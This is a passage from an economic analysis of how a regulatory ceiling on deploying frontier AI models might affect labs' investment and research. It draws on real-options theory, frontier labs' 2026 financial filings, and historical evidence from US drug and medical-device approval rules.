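Here r is the risk-free interest rate, and σ is the volatility, or how much the project's value typically moves in a year. The payout rate, δ, is the yearly income from a finished project as a share of its value. A firm gives up that income while it waits. With r and δ both at 0.04 and σ at 0.2, b is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. If σ rises to 0.4, b falls to 1.37 and the trigger rises to 3.7 times the cost. For a training run that costs 10, the lab would wait until the model was worth 37.

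These multiples are almost certainly too high for frontier AI. A payout rate of 4% suits an office building, which earns rent for decades, but a frontier model earns much of its income before the next one replaces it. With a payout rate of 50% and volatility still at 0.4, the trigger is only 1.17 times the cost. Ordinary uncertainty about demand should therefore delay training only a little.

The ruling example has a similar flaw, because it counts a year's interest as the lab's only cost of waiting and assumes the market will still be there afterwards.

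### Rivals, long projects and footholds

Suppose a rival trains its own model while the lab waits, and takes half of S. After a favorable ruling the lab would get 3 + 7 − 10 = 0, so waiting is worth nothing. Training now is still worth 1.4, so the lab trains now. It would switch from waiting to training now once it expected the rival to take about a third of its sales.

The table gives the highest chance of a block at which the lab would still train immediately, with I at 10, S at 14 and a discount rate of 10%.

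| Value of internal use (N) | Now or never | Can wait a year, no rival | Can wait a year, but a rival takes half of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 10 | always trains | always trains | always trains |

With one strong rival, the lab behaves almost as if it had no option to wait. In investment races generally, when several firms have the same opportunity, each fears that the others will move first, and competition can remove nearly all the value of waiting. That fear remains under a ceiling that applies to every lab, because each lab wants a finished model ready for the day after the ruling, even though none can sell before it.

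Rivalry can also delay investment. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) studies two firms that may invest in competing research projects, and finds two kinds of outcome. In the first, one firm invests early and the other follows. In the second, both wait longer than a single firm would alone, which makes sense if each knows that investing would set off a race. Frontier labs look more like the first case. The second is roughly what people who want coordinated pacing hope for, and a ceiling might make it easier to reach because it reduces the reward for moving first.

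A lab facing both a ruling and a rival has a third option: start the run now and wait for the ruling before finishing it. Suppose the lab can keep up with the rival by spending 4 now and the other 6 after a favorable ruling. If the ruling goes against it, the lab stops and loses the 4. This plan is worth 0.6 × (17 − 6)/1.1 − 4 = 2, compared with 1.4 for training in full at once and 0 for waiting. A pending ceiling might therefore lead labs to leave many projects half-finished, and an outsider who counted only new training runs would miss this effect.

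Long construction times are another reason to go ahead. A firm that waits for good news and then needs years to build will miss much of the good market it was waiting for. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models a company, such as an electric utility, that has to meet uncertain demand. When new capacity takes a year to build, more uncertainty makes the company invest later and build bigger plants. When it takes eight years, uncertainty has much less effect, and for plausible numbers more of it makes the company invest slightly earlier and build smaller plants. According to the paper, an earlier model by Bar-Ilan and Strange had a similar result for timing.

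This result holds only when lags are long, though. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reworks Bar-Ilan and Strange's model and finds that uncertainty still reduces investment when lags are short, but that when they are long, investment first rises with uncertainty and then falls. A lab has projects of both kinds. A training run takes months, while a data center with its own power supply can take years. So a lab unsure about a ceiling might well postpone a run while it goes on ordering buildings and power. If a favorable ruling then came late or never, the lab would have more computing capacity than it could use.

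A lab may also train early to gain a foothold in a later market. Kulatilaka and Perotti (1998), in *Strategic Growth Options*, show that when an early investment gives a firm a strong advantage over its competitors, more uncertainty can encourage it to invest. For example, suppose that training a model now would let a lab take half of the next market for a further payment of 8. If that market is certain to be worth 20, the foothold is worth 10 − 8 = 2. If the market is equally likely to be worth 0 or 40, the lab pays the 8 only in the good case, where it gains 20 − 8 = 12, so the foothold is worth 6 on average. Labs talk about superintelligence similarly, as a market that may be worth nothing or nearly everything. A ceiling that might be lifted adds to this uncertainty, and a lab that kept training would be better placed if it were lifted.

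The spending also varies in how irreversible it is. A lab can never recover the cost of a finished run, but it can use its chips for something else or sell them. The chips would sell for less if a ceiling forced every frontier lab to cut back, because the labs would all be selling at the same time. Pindyck makes the same point with a steel plant, which only another steel company would want, and would want least when demand for steel is down.

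### Computing power

A ceiling can give research more computing power in the short run and less later. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power and uses 40 to serve customers and 60 for research. A rule then limits serving to 25. The lab already has the chips, so it moves the spare 15 units to research, which immediately rises from 60 to 75.

The lab's income limits how much computing power it can buy next. Without the ceiling, the lab would have had 200 units in the second year and given 120 of them to research, at the old split. With less income it has only 120, and at the new split 90 go to research. In the first year, then, research has a quarter more computing power than it would have had without the ceiling, and in the second year a quarter less. Over the two years it gets 165 units instead of 180.

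The effect on research in the second year depends largely on how far the lab's purchase falls. If the lab could still buy 160 units, research would get 120 that year, the same as without a ceiling, and would already have gained in the first year. Because data centers take long to build, a lab may have committed to next year's capacity before the ceiling arrives. The extra research could then last for two or three years before the cuts began. An official who used the first year's figures to judge whether a ceiling was slowing research would be misled, because more chips go to research that year.

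A ceiling on capability might not reduce serving, because customers can keep using the older models, and some who would have moved to a new one will use the old one more. Serving then stays near 40 units and the lab has no spare chips to move. Only rules that withdraw models already on sale, or that hold back a model customers would have used in addition to the old ones, free up much computing power. Under an ordinary capability threshold, research depends mainly on how long the older models earn enough to pay for it.

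### Competition at the ceiling

Under a common ceiling, the labs that reach the limit first will earn good margins, because nobody can sell anything better, but those margins may not last. Other labs are still improving, and they can keep releasing better models until they reach the limit too. Several companies will then sell models of about the same quality, and customers will choose on price.

In most industries a firm in this position would try to make something better. In 2005 the economist Philippe Aghion and four co-authors described this as escaping competition. When firms are level and competing hard, each earns little, so each has a lot to gain by pulling ahead. The economists found the opposite for firms that are well behind, because fierce competition reduces what those firms would earn by catching up. Together, these effects produced an inverted U in their data on British companies,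 in which innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

At a capability limit, labs can no longer escape competition by releasing a better model. Suppose each lab earns 6 while it has the best model and 1 once the others have matched it. Ordinarily, a better model would bring back the 6, a gain of 5. If the better model is above the limit, its public release brings in nothing, so the labs have low margins and can't raise them through capability. They will compete instead on speed, reliability, the software around the model and the cost of running it. Some of this is also capability work, because a method that halves the cost of serving customers makes it cheaper to run thousands of copies on internal research.

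Followers might also stop short of the ceiling. Suppose a lab that is behind needs to spend 10 to reach it, gets 3 from internal use, and expects to share a crowded market in which S has fallen from 14 to 6. The ceiling allows its model, but 3 + 6 is less than 10, so the lab doesn't train it. The leaders would then keep better margins than if followers caught up. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, similarly concludes that strict safety standards reduce profits throughout the supply chain and could drive a model provider out of the market. His analysis covers everyday errors, such as bad advice to customers, but not catastrophic risks.

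Customers' experience with a lab's models may also protect its margins. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a company that builds an application on a developer's AI model. As people use the application, the company learns to get good results from that family of models, and switching to another becomes more expensive. The developer may therefore charge a low fee at first to keep the customer later. If this is right, a lab whose release is blocked while a rival's is allowed will lose future sales as well as current ones, because customers will be learning to work with the rival's models. S in the basic calculation should then be higher, which makes the ceiling a stronger deterrent.

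Xu and colleagues also find that a developer has more trouble keeping customers who can carry their experience over to another model. Microsoft's plan to rotate models from several labs through its own software suggests that large customers are trying to do this. Because Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying models fixed, their analysis can't show whether labs would do less capability work.

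### How fast society should adopt

The calculations so far are from the lab's point of view. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) instead ask how quickly society should adopt a new technology that might be harmful. In their model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage proportional to how good the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

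Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. So society should begin with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm and add others as confidence grows. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a disaster has a 20% initial chance of coming, would take 20 years on average to arrive, and would do damage of between one and five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors using the new technology when disaster struck would be unable to go back to the old one. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

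Faster improvement can justify slower adoption because the possible damage grows with the technology's quality, and the gains lie so far in the future that a short delay loses little. With the paper's formula and numbers, the first sector should adopt a faster-improving technology after about 9 years and a slower-improving one after 18, even though the faster-improving technology takes longer to reach the last sector. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, the result reverses and faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

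Without regulation, companies adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use can correct this if it equals the expected harm to everyone else. Suppose a disaster would cost a sector four times its output and its companies would bear half the cost. In the slower of the two cases, the right initial tax would be about 71% of what the sector produces with the technology. A single tax rate for all sectors can delay adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt, which is a problem if the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable.

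Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and bars the others until a set date. This is the closest thing in their analysis to a deployment ceiling. But most proposed ceilings restrict models rather than uses, so a capability threshold would keep a strong model out of low-risk and high-risk sectors alike. The White House's tiers do distinguish between users, but in almost the reverse order, since the executive order calls for operators of critical infrastructure to get security tools early. That early access is meant for defense, whereas nobody in Acemoglu and Lensman's model needs the new technology to protect themselves from others who have it.

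The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies liable after harm occurs works better in many scenarios than restricting them in advance. In the lab's calculation, liability lowers S by the damages the lab expects to pay. If those damages are 4, S falls from 14 to 10 and the lab still trains, whereas it would not if a block were certain.

Several of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions fit AI reasonably well. A more capable model can do more damage, and companies that reorganize around AI may find it hard to go back, at least if they have laid off the people who used to do the work.

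Their treatment of learning fits less well. In their model, society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They defend this as a simplification because people can recognize many misuses before adoption is widespread, but they accept that early use might teach more. The AI Futures Project's case against delay depends on early use teaching more. If the project is right, a ceiling delays the information that would justify lifting it. A safe year with one model is also weaker evidence about the next model than the calculation assumes, because the next one may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't, and confidence would have to be rebuilt, at least partly, with each generation.

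The formulas apply only if the new technology improves at a rate below the one at which society discounts the future, which is 4% in the example. AI that automated its own research could exceed that rate within a year.

For a deployment ceiling, the model's most important assumption is that the new technology improves at a fixed rate whether or not anyone uses it. In this model, a ceiling can't slow capability work, because sales don't fund research. It also can't push that work inside a lab, because a technology has no effect, harmful or otherwise, until some sector adopts it. Either possibility would change the answer. If less revenue cut the technology's growth from 3.8% to 2.6% a year, with the other numbers unchanged, full adoption would be optimal in about 40 years instead of almost 60, so slower research would be a reason to lift the ceiling sooner. If unreleased models went on building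 their successors, the technology could cause damage before society had, by the model's measure, begun to adopt it.

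## How far sales pay for capability work

The effect of a ceiling depends on who pays for the research, because a lab can want to train a model but lack the money. Anthropic's finances are the best documented, because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Figures for OpenAI come mostly from press reports.

### What customers paid in 2026

Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). Serving customers accounted for $2.4 billion of computing costs, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That leaves about $6.5 billion for research and other internal work. After paying the computing costs of serving customers,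 Anthropic had $13.9 billion left, more than twice that amount. It also had to pay salaries and many other expenses, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) still puts its cash flow for the half-year at positive $3.9 billion.

Anthropic's sales paid for all of its capability work and left a surplus. If serving costs fell in proportion to sales and nothing else changed, revenue would have to drop by about 28% before the surplus disappeared.

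Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for Anthropic's third quarter, which would be a profit of a little under $2 billion on revenue of $17 billion. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the same quarter and attributed it largely to computing costs. That explanation is hard to reconcile with an analysis by You for the research group Epoch AI. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter. The loss more likely had the same cause that Mowshowitz identifies for an earlier $80 billion loss. Anthropic had issued notes whose value rose with its share price, and it had to record the increase as a loss although no cash left the company.

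OpenAI's customers pay for much less of its work. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI’s most important number* that its annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) that it was about $50 billion by the end of November and had barely changed in two months. In *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, The Next Web (2026) put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and the adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion. On those numbers, OpenAI spent about $21 billion that quarter and customers covered slightly less than half.

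Google and Meta can pay for research out of advertising, so neither needs to sell a new model to pay its researchers in the near term. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) put planned capital spending for the year at up to $205 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet, and up to $145 billion for Meta. Much of that is not for frontier research, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's computing bill. Both companies still have limits on what they can spend. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed both into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in.

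### How labs divide their computing power

Less than a third of Anthropic's first-half computing bill went to serving customers and most went to research and development, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which is 27% of the $8.945 billion bill. This is consistent with the leaked investor letter that Dwarkesh Patel used, in which the company's own work made up over 70%. Kahn also puts research computing and infrastructure at $9.7 billion, but that exceeds the whole bill, so it probably includes other costs.

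OpenAI had a similar split in 2024, when it was much smaller. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that the company spent around $7 billion on computing that year, most of it on research. Only a minority of the research spending went to the final training runs of models it released.

Anthropic uses much less computing power to serve customers than to do research, but each dollar of computing used for serving brought in nearly seven dollars of revenue. If a ceiling had cut serving computing and revenue by a third in the first half of 2026, Anthropic could have moved about $0.8 billion of computing to research, increasing research computing by 12%. It would also have lost $5.4 billion of revenue, more than four-fifths of what it spent on research computing.

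### Contracts that outlast a ceiling

The gain would come first, because labs buy computing power years ahead. According to Rubio-Licht, Anthropic reported in early November that it had commitments of more than $895 billion and expected to incur about $448 billion of that before the end of 2030. The $448 billion averages about $105 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was running at about $68 billion a year.

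Estimates from the October version of the prospectus are lower and depend on what is counted. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a range of $542 billion to $567 billion, while Kahn included chip leases and got as much as $750 billion. Forlini's list of deals includes up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX through 2029 and $125.2 billion in rent over five years for data centers that partners will run for Anthropic. By September, OpenAI had promised about $750 billion, compared with Anthropic's $517 billion, according to *AI: Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026).

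Anthropic owes much of this money no matter how little its customers use. If a ceiling left some of its chips without customers, the company would save almost nothing by leaving them idle and could run experiments on them at almost no extra cost. It could also make the switch quickly. According to Podcast Alpha's *Anthropic is Winning*, the company meets every day to divide its computing power among customers and research. For a while, then, a ceiling would probably give capability work more computing power, as in the earlier example of a lab with a fixed stock of chips.

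Later the same contracts would become a burden. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June its customers had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion of future service, by Kahn's account, while Anthropic had promised cloud companies at least $475 billion. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may have taken on obligations "based on revenue expectations that may not be realized". The warning is about ordinary business risks, but a ceiling that limited revenue would also make those obligations harder to meet.

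Some of the contracts are easier to cancel than their size suggests. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites one from SpaceX's prospectus that costs Anthropic $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could drop $15 billion a year of spending within three months, and SpaceX could cancel just as quickly if it doubted that Anthropic would pay. By contrast, a lease on a 401-megawatt campus in Kentucky runs for twenty years. A lab short of cash would presumably cancel the short-notice contracts first, so its research could shrink well before the long contracts ended.

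It would probably also find another user for the capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so there are plenty of other users.

### Savings and investors

Anthropic could operate for a long time without customers if it did not try to advance. Before it went public, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, by Mowshowitz's count. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78, nearly all of them new shares whose proceeds would go to the company. Strong demand let it raise both the number of shares and the price. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the base offering was 980 million shares at $83, or about $81 billion.

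That gives the company over $200 billion. With no revenue, this would cover five years of computing at the third quarter's rate of about $40 billion a year. But You finds that Anthropic's computing bill has been quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's tripling. If Anthropic's bill kept growing at that rate, the money would last about 18 months. Savings could sustain research at its present level under a ceiling, but continued growth depends on customers or new investors.

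New investors care mostly about sales several years away. The data firm PitchBook calculated that a pre-sale valuation of Anthropic at $965 billion made sense only if revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Revenue would have to grow roughly 50% to 60% a year from the third quarter's rate to reach that range. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, and the same ratio of revenue to value would require more than $600 billion in 2030 revenue.

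This year's sales are small compared with that. A delay that wiped out a quarter's sales would cost Anthropic about $17 billion, or 1% of its first-day value. A rule that convinced investors it could never sell its next three models might remove a large part of that value without reducing that year's revenue. PitchBook also estimated that the company's fair value would fall by 70% to 81% if its gross margin dropped below 35%, from the roughly 44% PitchBook estimated for the second quarter. Price competition at a capability limit could therefore reduce the company's value more than lost sales would.

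Anthropic would keep the money it has already raised if its share price fell, but raising more would become more expensive. A ceiling announced now would therefore probably do more harm to OpenAI, which is losing money and hasn't yet sold shares to the public, than to Anthropic, which did so in November.

Hutcheson argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, a case study of Anthropic, that a shortage of finance is unlikely to stop computing power from growing in the near term. That seems right if labs can sell what they build. But much of the finance depends on other companies' confidence in those sales. For example, according to Cape Fear Advisors, Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of the debt of a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom might be less willing to repeat the deal under a lasting ceiling.

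### What Anthropic told its investors

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted its warning that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

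Anthropic was more guarded about slowing down. Mowshowitz thinks it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow its capability work unless the whole industry does. Anthropic has since softened this position slightly. On 30 November, Amodei announced a six-week delay to its next model that did not depend on other labs slowing down.

Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic's business plan centers on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If sales fell, a company that has told its shareholders this would be more likely to cut product work first than internal research.

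Shareholders would have little power to make Anthropic choose differently. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must weigh their financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated public benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally appoint most of the directors, and the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside investors can't force the board to release a model, or to stop spending on one it can't release, but they can sell their shares or refuse to buy more.

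Investors had already seen the government put an export control on Anthropic's models in June. Fortune (2026) then quoted the cloud analyst David Linthicum as saying of the coming share sale, "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk". Five months later, investors paid more than the company had first asked. They will evidently accept the risk of a restriction, at least when sales are growing this fast, but a permanent ceiling would test that willingness much more severely.

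### Who would lose most

Anthropic earns more than 80% of its revenue from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). If a ceiling stopped all its releases for six months, those models would age without replacements. If customers then cut their spending on them by a quarter, Anthropic would lose about 20% of its revenue but still have a surplus, based on its first-half figures. A cut of about 35% would eliminate the surplus. If customers cut that spending by half, Anthropic would lose 40% of its revenue and have to draw on its savings.

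How much business a lab would lose depends on what its rivals could sell. If a regulator refused only Anthropic's model, business customers could move to OpenAI or Google almost at once. Under a ceiling on every lab, they would have less reason to leave, and many would keep the model they had. The third quarter suggests that customers may stay even when a lab falls behind. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had lost ground to OpenAI's by then and that customers disliked several of them, yet revenue grew by 45% in three months. Falling behind for a quarter seems to have slowed the company's growth rather than reduced its existing business. But demand for AI was rising fast, and a ceiling could do more damage in a market growing more slowly.

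A common ceiling might help a lab's finances in one way, by keeping its older models on sale for longer. Scott Bickley, an adviser at the research firm Infotech, told Rubio-Licht that profitability requires some combination of higher prices, cheaper serving and a longer useful life for the capital.

Google is better protected than the specialist labs because most of its advertising and search income doesn't depend on offering the public the strongest model. A ceiling would still affect it, since it supplies Anthropic with computing power and owns part of the company. Meta has no stake on that scale and could use a model withheld from the public to improve its own advertising. Companies like these could keep training after a specialist lab ran short of cash, and could buy the chips it gave up. A ceiling might therefore move capability work toward the richest companies and slow it less than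 the specialist labs' losses would suggest.

A trailing lab still below a capability threshold would gain at first, because the rule would not yet stop its releases. Rubio-Licht reports that many business customers are already turning to open or cheaper models. But trailing labs often have poor finances already. Elon Musk said in November that Grok Bot, his company's AI agent, cost far too much to serve relative to its revenue, and protection from stronger rivals wouldn't reduce that cost.

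### Missing figures

Nobody outside the labs knows how customers would respond if the best models stayed off the market. Azhar's 80% is the nearest thing to evidence, but it measures what people bought when the new models were available. A better test would compare a lab's sales of each model before and after a delayed release, and count how many of its customers went to a competitor.

How labs divide their computing power between research and serving is also uncertain outside Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), first published in September, gives outsiders' estimates of this division for five developers, including capacity they rent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate computing power. The company plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures, and it expects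 its own allocation to shift if labs coordinated to slow down. Even with such figures, "research and development" is too broad a category for judging a ceiling, because it can include safety work as well as training a more capable successor.

OpenAI has not published accounts as full as Anthropic's, and Alphabet and Meta don't report the costs and income of their AI labs separately. The cancellation terms of most large computing contracts are private. Without those terms, outsiders can add up what a lab has promised to spend but can't tell how much of that spending it could cancel, or how soon lost sales would affect its research.

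## What drug approval did to pharmaceutical research

No government has kept frontier AI models off the market long enough to show how labs' research responds. Drug companies, however, have needed federal permission to sell a new drug in the United States since 1938. Drug approval is the closest long-running case of a deployment ceiling, and it most resembles the approval rule in the MONITOR Act.

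The 1938 law was fairly mild. A company had to show that its drug was safe, and it could start selling if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't reject the drug within 60 days (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, 1978). OpenAI's blueprint for AI has a similar default.

Then a sedative called thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mainly in Europe, and Congress tightened the law in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, in addition to proving that it was safe. Before testing a drug on people, they had to give the FDA the results of animal tests and a plan for the human tests. The FDA also gained control over advertising claims, and drugs were no longer approved automatically if the agency didn't respond. The average wait for approval rose from about 7 months before 1962 to 27 months by 1967, although the data are crude.

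### Fewer new drugs, more spending

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of the amendments in 1973. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs containing a compound that nobody has sold before. Companies introduced about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the drop was due to the law, Peltzman worked out how introductions had followed measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions, between 1948 and 1962 and projected that relationship forward. Introductions after 1962 fell far short of the projection, and he attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments. He also found that the law apparently hadn't just kept out drugs that didn't work, since ratings by three groups of experts suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective both before 1962 and after.

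Grabowski and colleagues objected that such a shortfall also includes the effects of everything else that changed. Chemists might have already made the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious even without a new law, and companies might have adopted more expensive safety tests anyway to avoid lawsuits. All of this should have affected Britain too, so the three economists used it as a control. In 1963 Britain began to review the safety of new drugs before sale, but it didn't require proof that they worked until 1971.

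The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced at home for every million dollars of research, in 1963 dollars.

| Years | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, pharmaceutical research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues assumed that without the 1962 amendments, American productivity would have fallen 15% a year, as Britain's did. On that assumption, the amendments multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3 and accounted for more than a third of the total increase.

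They meant this estimate to be on the low side. British companies faced somewhat stricter rules at home after 1963 and had to satisfy the FDA to sell in America, so regulation probably caused part of the British decline too. When Britain tightened its own law in 1971, its productivity fell by more than half, while America's fell by about a quarter. The main weakness is that the British figures start in 1960, which leaves only two years to compare with what came after. Even so, this is better evidence than Peltzman's projection, because it allows for other causes.

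American drug introductions fell from 233 in the five years to 1961 to 93 in the next five, but this isn't evidence that companies did less research. The drop came too soon for reduced research to be the main cause. By the economists' own estimates, a drug introduced in 1962 had taken four years to develop, and one introduced in 1966 more than six, so companies had begun work on nearly all of these drugs before the amendments. The early drop must consist largely of drugs already on their way to market that the new rules delayed or stopped. A sudden drop in AI releases under a ceiling would likewise not be evidence that labs were doing less capability work.

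Research spending rose severalfold while the number of new drugs fell. One estimate that Grabowski and colleagues cite put the cost of developing a new drug at $1.2 million in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972. In the 1950s about a third of the drugs that entered human trials reached the market, but by the 1970s fewer than a tenth did. Much of the extra money presumably paid for the tests the FDA required. Total research spending could rise under an AI approval rule for the same reason, even if labs spent less on making models more capable.

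Nobody knows how much companies would have spent on research without the amendments. The economist David Schwartzman estimated that the pre-tax return on drug research fell from 22.8% in the early 1960s to 6.6% for drugs introduced between 1966 and 1972. If he was right, companies had good reason to cut back later, and Grabowski and colleagues thought that much of this cutback was still to come.

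### What companies chose to develop

Approval rules can also change which products a company works on, because some take much longer to test than others. Budish, Roin and Williams studied this for cancer treatments in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). To win approval, a company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longer when the patients would have lived for years anyway. One trial for advanced prostate cancer took 3 years, while one for early prostate cancer took 18. A private company paid for the short trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for the long one.

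The wait matters commercially because an American patent lasts 20 years from the application, which a company usually files soon after discovering the drug. A 3-year trial leaves up to 17 years of protected sales, while an 18-year trial leaves at most 2, although a 1984 law can restore as many as 5 of the lost years. Companies may also be impatient, and the study can't show which reason matters more.

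Budish and colleagues sorted the cancer trials in a public registry from 1973 to 2011 into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer. Nearly 12,000 trials were for patients whose cancer had spread through the body, about 10% of whom survive five years. Just over 6,000 were for patients with localized cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long, and only 523 aimed to prevent cancer. Across the groups, a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

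To check whether early cancers are simply harder to find drugs for, the economists looked at leukemia and other blood cancers, where the FDA often accepts better blood counts as evidence and a company needn't wait to see how long patients live. In these cancers, longer survival did not go with fewer trials. Blood cancers also did not attract more trials when patients die quickly and using blood counts saves little time, which suggests that they are not simply easier to study.

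The economists also compared publicly and privately funded trials. Where the survival rate was 10 points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials, and privately funded trials dropped by a further 4.4%. Governments evidently prefer quick results too, but companies prefer them more strongly. This comparison is less reliable than the one with blood cancers, because about half of the trials in the registry don't list a sponsor.

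Budish and colleagues use the blood cancers to estimate that a one-year change in the time to market changes research investment by 7% to 23%. At that rate, a three-month delay would reduce investment by about 2% to 6%. They also estimate that Americans who received a cancer diagnosis in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits. Some of that loss would occur even if companies were as patient as society would like, because anyone would rather finish a project sooner.

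Research on European medical devices follows a similar logic. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review, describes a 2026 economic model in which time spent in regulatory review uses up patent life. In that model, three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%. The review notes that the claim that European delays reduce innovation had previously relied mostly on companies' own reports.

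These findings suggest that a ceiling on AI deployment would redirect research if some models took longer to approve than others. Suppose a regulator needed two months to test a model with little knowledge of advanced biology and a year to test one with extensive knowledge of it. Labs would probably remove that knowledge from the models they released to the public, and might put less effort into biology altogether. The regulator might want this, but it could also delay medical uses, as the cancer rules seem to have delayed work on prevention. Quicker tests would reduce the distortion if they were good substitutes for slow ones. Doctors have long experience of how blood counts relate to survival in leukemia, but safety tests for new AI models have no comparable record.

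#### Letting somebody else go first

The first company to submit a new kind of product for approval may have to teach the regulator how to judge it. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied three decades of American approvals for high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves. The first device of its type took 7.2 months (about 34%) longer to win approval than the next company's.

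The delay seems to have come more from uncertainty about what an application should contain than from unfamiliar technology. The FDA sometimes puts a device in a new category because its design has changed, even though the agency already knows the technology well. Among heart devices, being first in a new category added five to seven months, while being the first to use a technology had no detectable effect beyond that. After the FDA published its criteria for a type of device, approvals came about six months faster on average. However, only 15 of the applications that Stern studied came after such guidance, and the FDA may have chosen devices that were about to get easier to judge.

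The share of small, financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among the firms that followed, depending on the definition. These firms may wait for a richer company to go first, or they may be less able to invent a new type of device. Stern did not observe which firms waited, so either explanation is possible.

A device maker delayed by seven months lost money but rarely lost the market, because a pioneer had an average of 3.8 years before the FDA approved a second device of the same type. A frontier lab's lead may last only a few months, so a seven-month delay could use up all of it. If an approval rule were hardest on the first applicant, a lab might well prefer to be the first to build a model but the second to submit one.

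The FDA has long had standard procedures for drugs, and the first company to enter a drug market gets its decision slightly sooner than the second. The penalty for pioneers therefore seems to depend on how settled the rules are. The White House's AI framework uses classified tests, so AI labs are in a position closer to that of companies whose devices had no guidance.

### How much the size of the market matters

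Changes in the number of likely customers offer another way to estimate how research responds to sales. As the American population aged, some categories of drugs gained potential buyers and others lost them, for reasons unrelated to drug research. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used these shifts to compare the categories. In an early version of the paper, a 1% larger market led to 4% to 6% more new drugs, including generics. The January 2004 draft put the effect at about 5% for non-generic drugs alone, and the published abstract describes it only as large.

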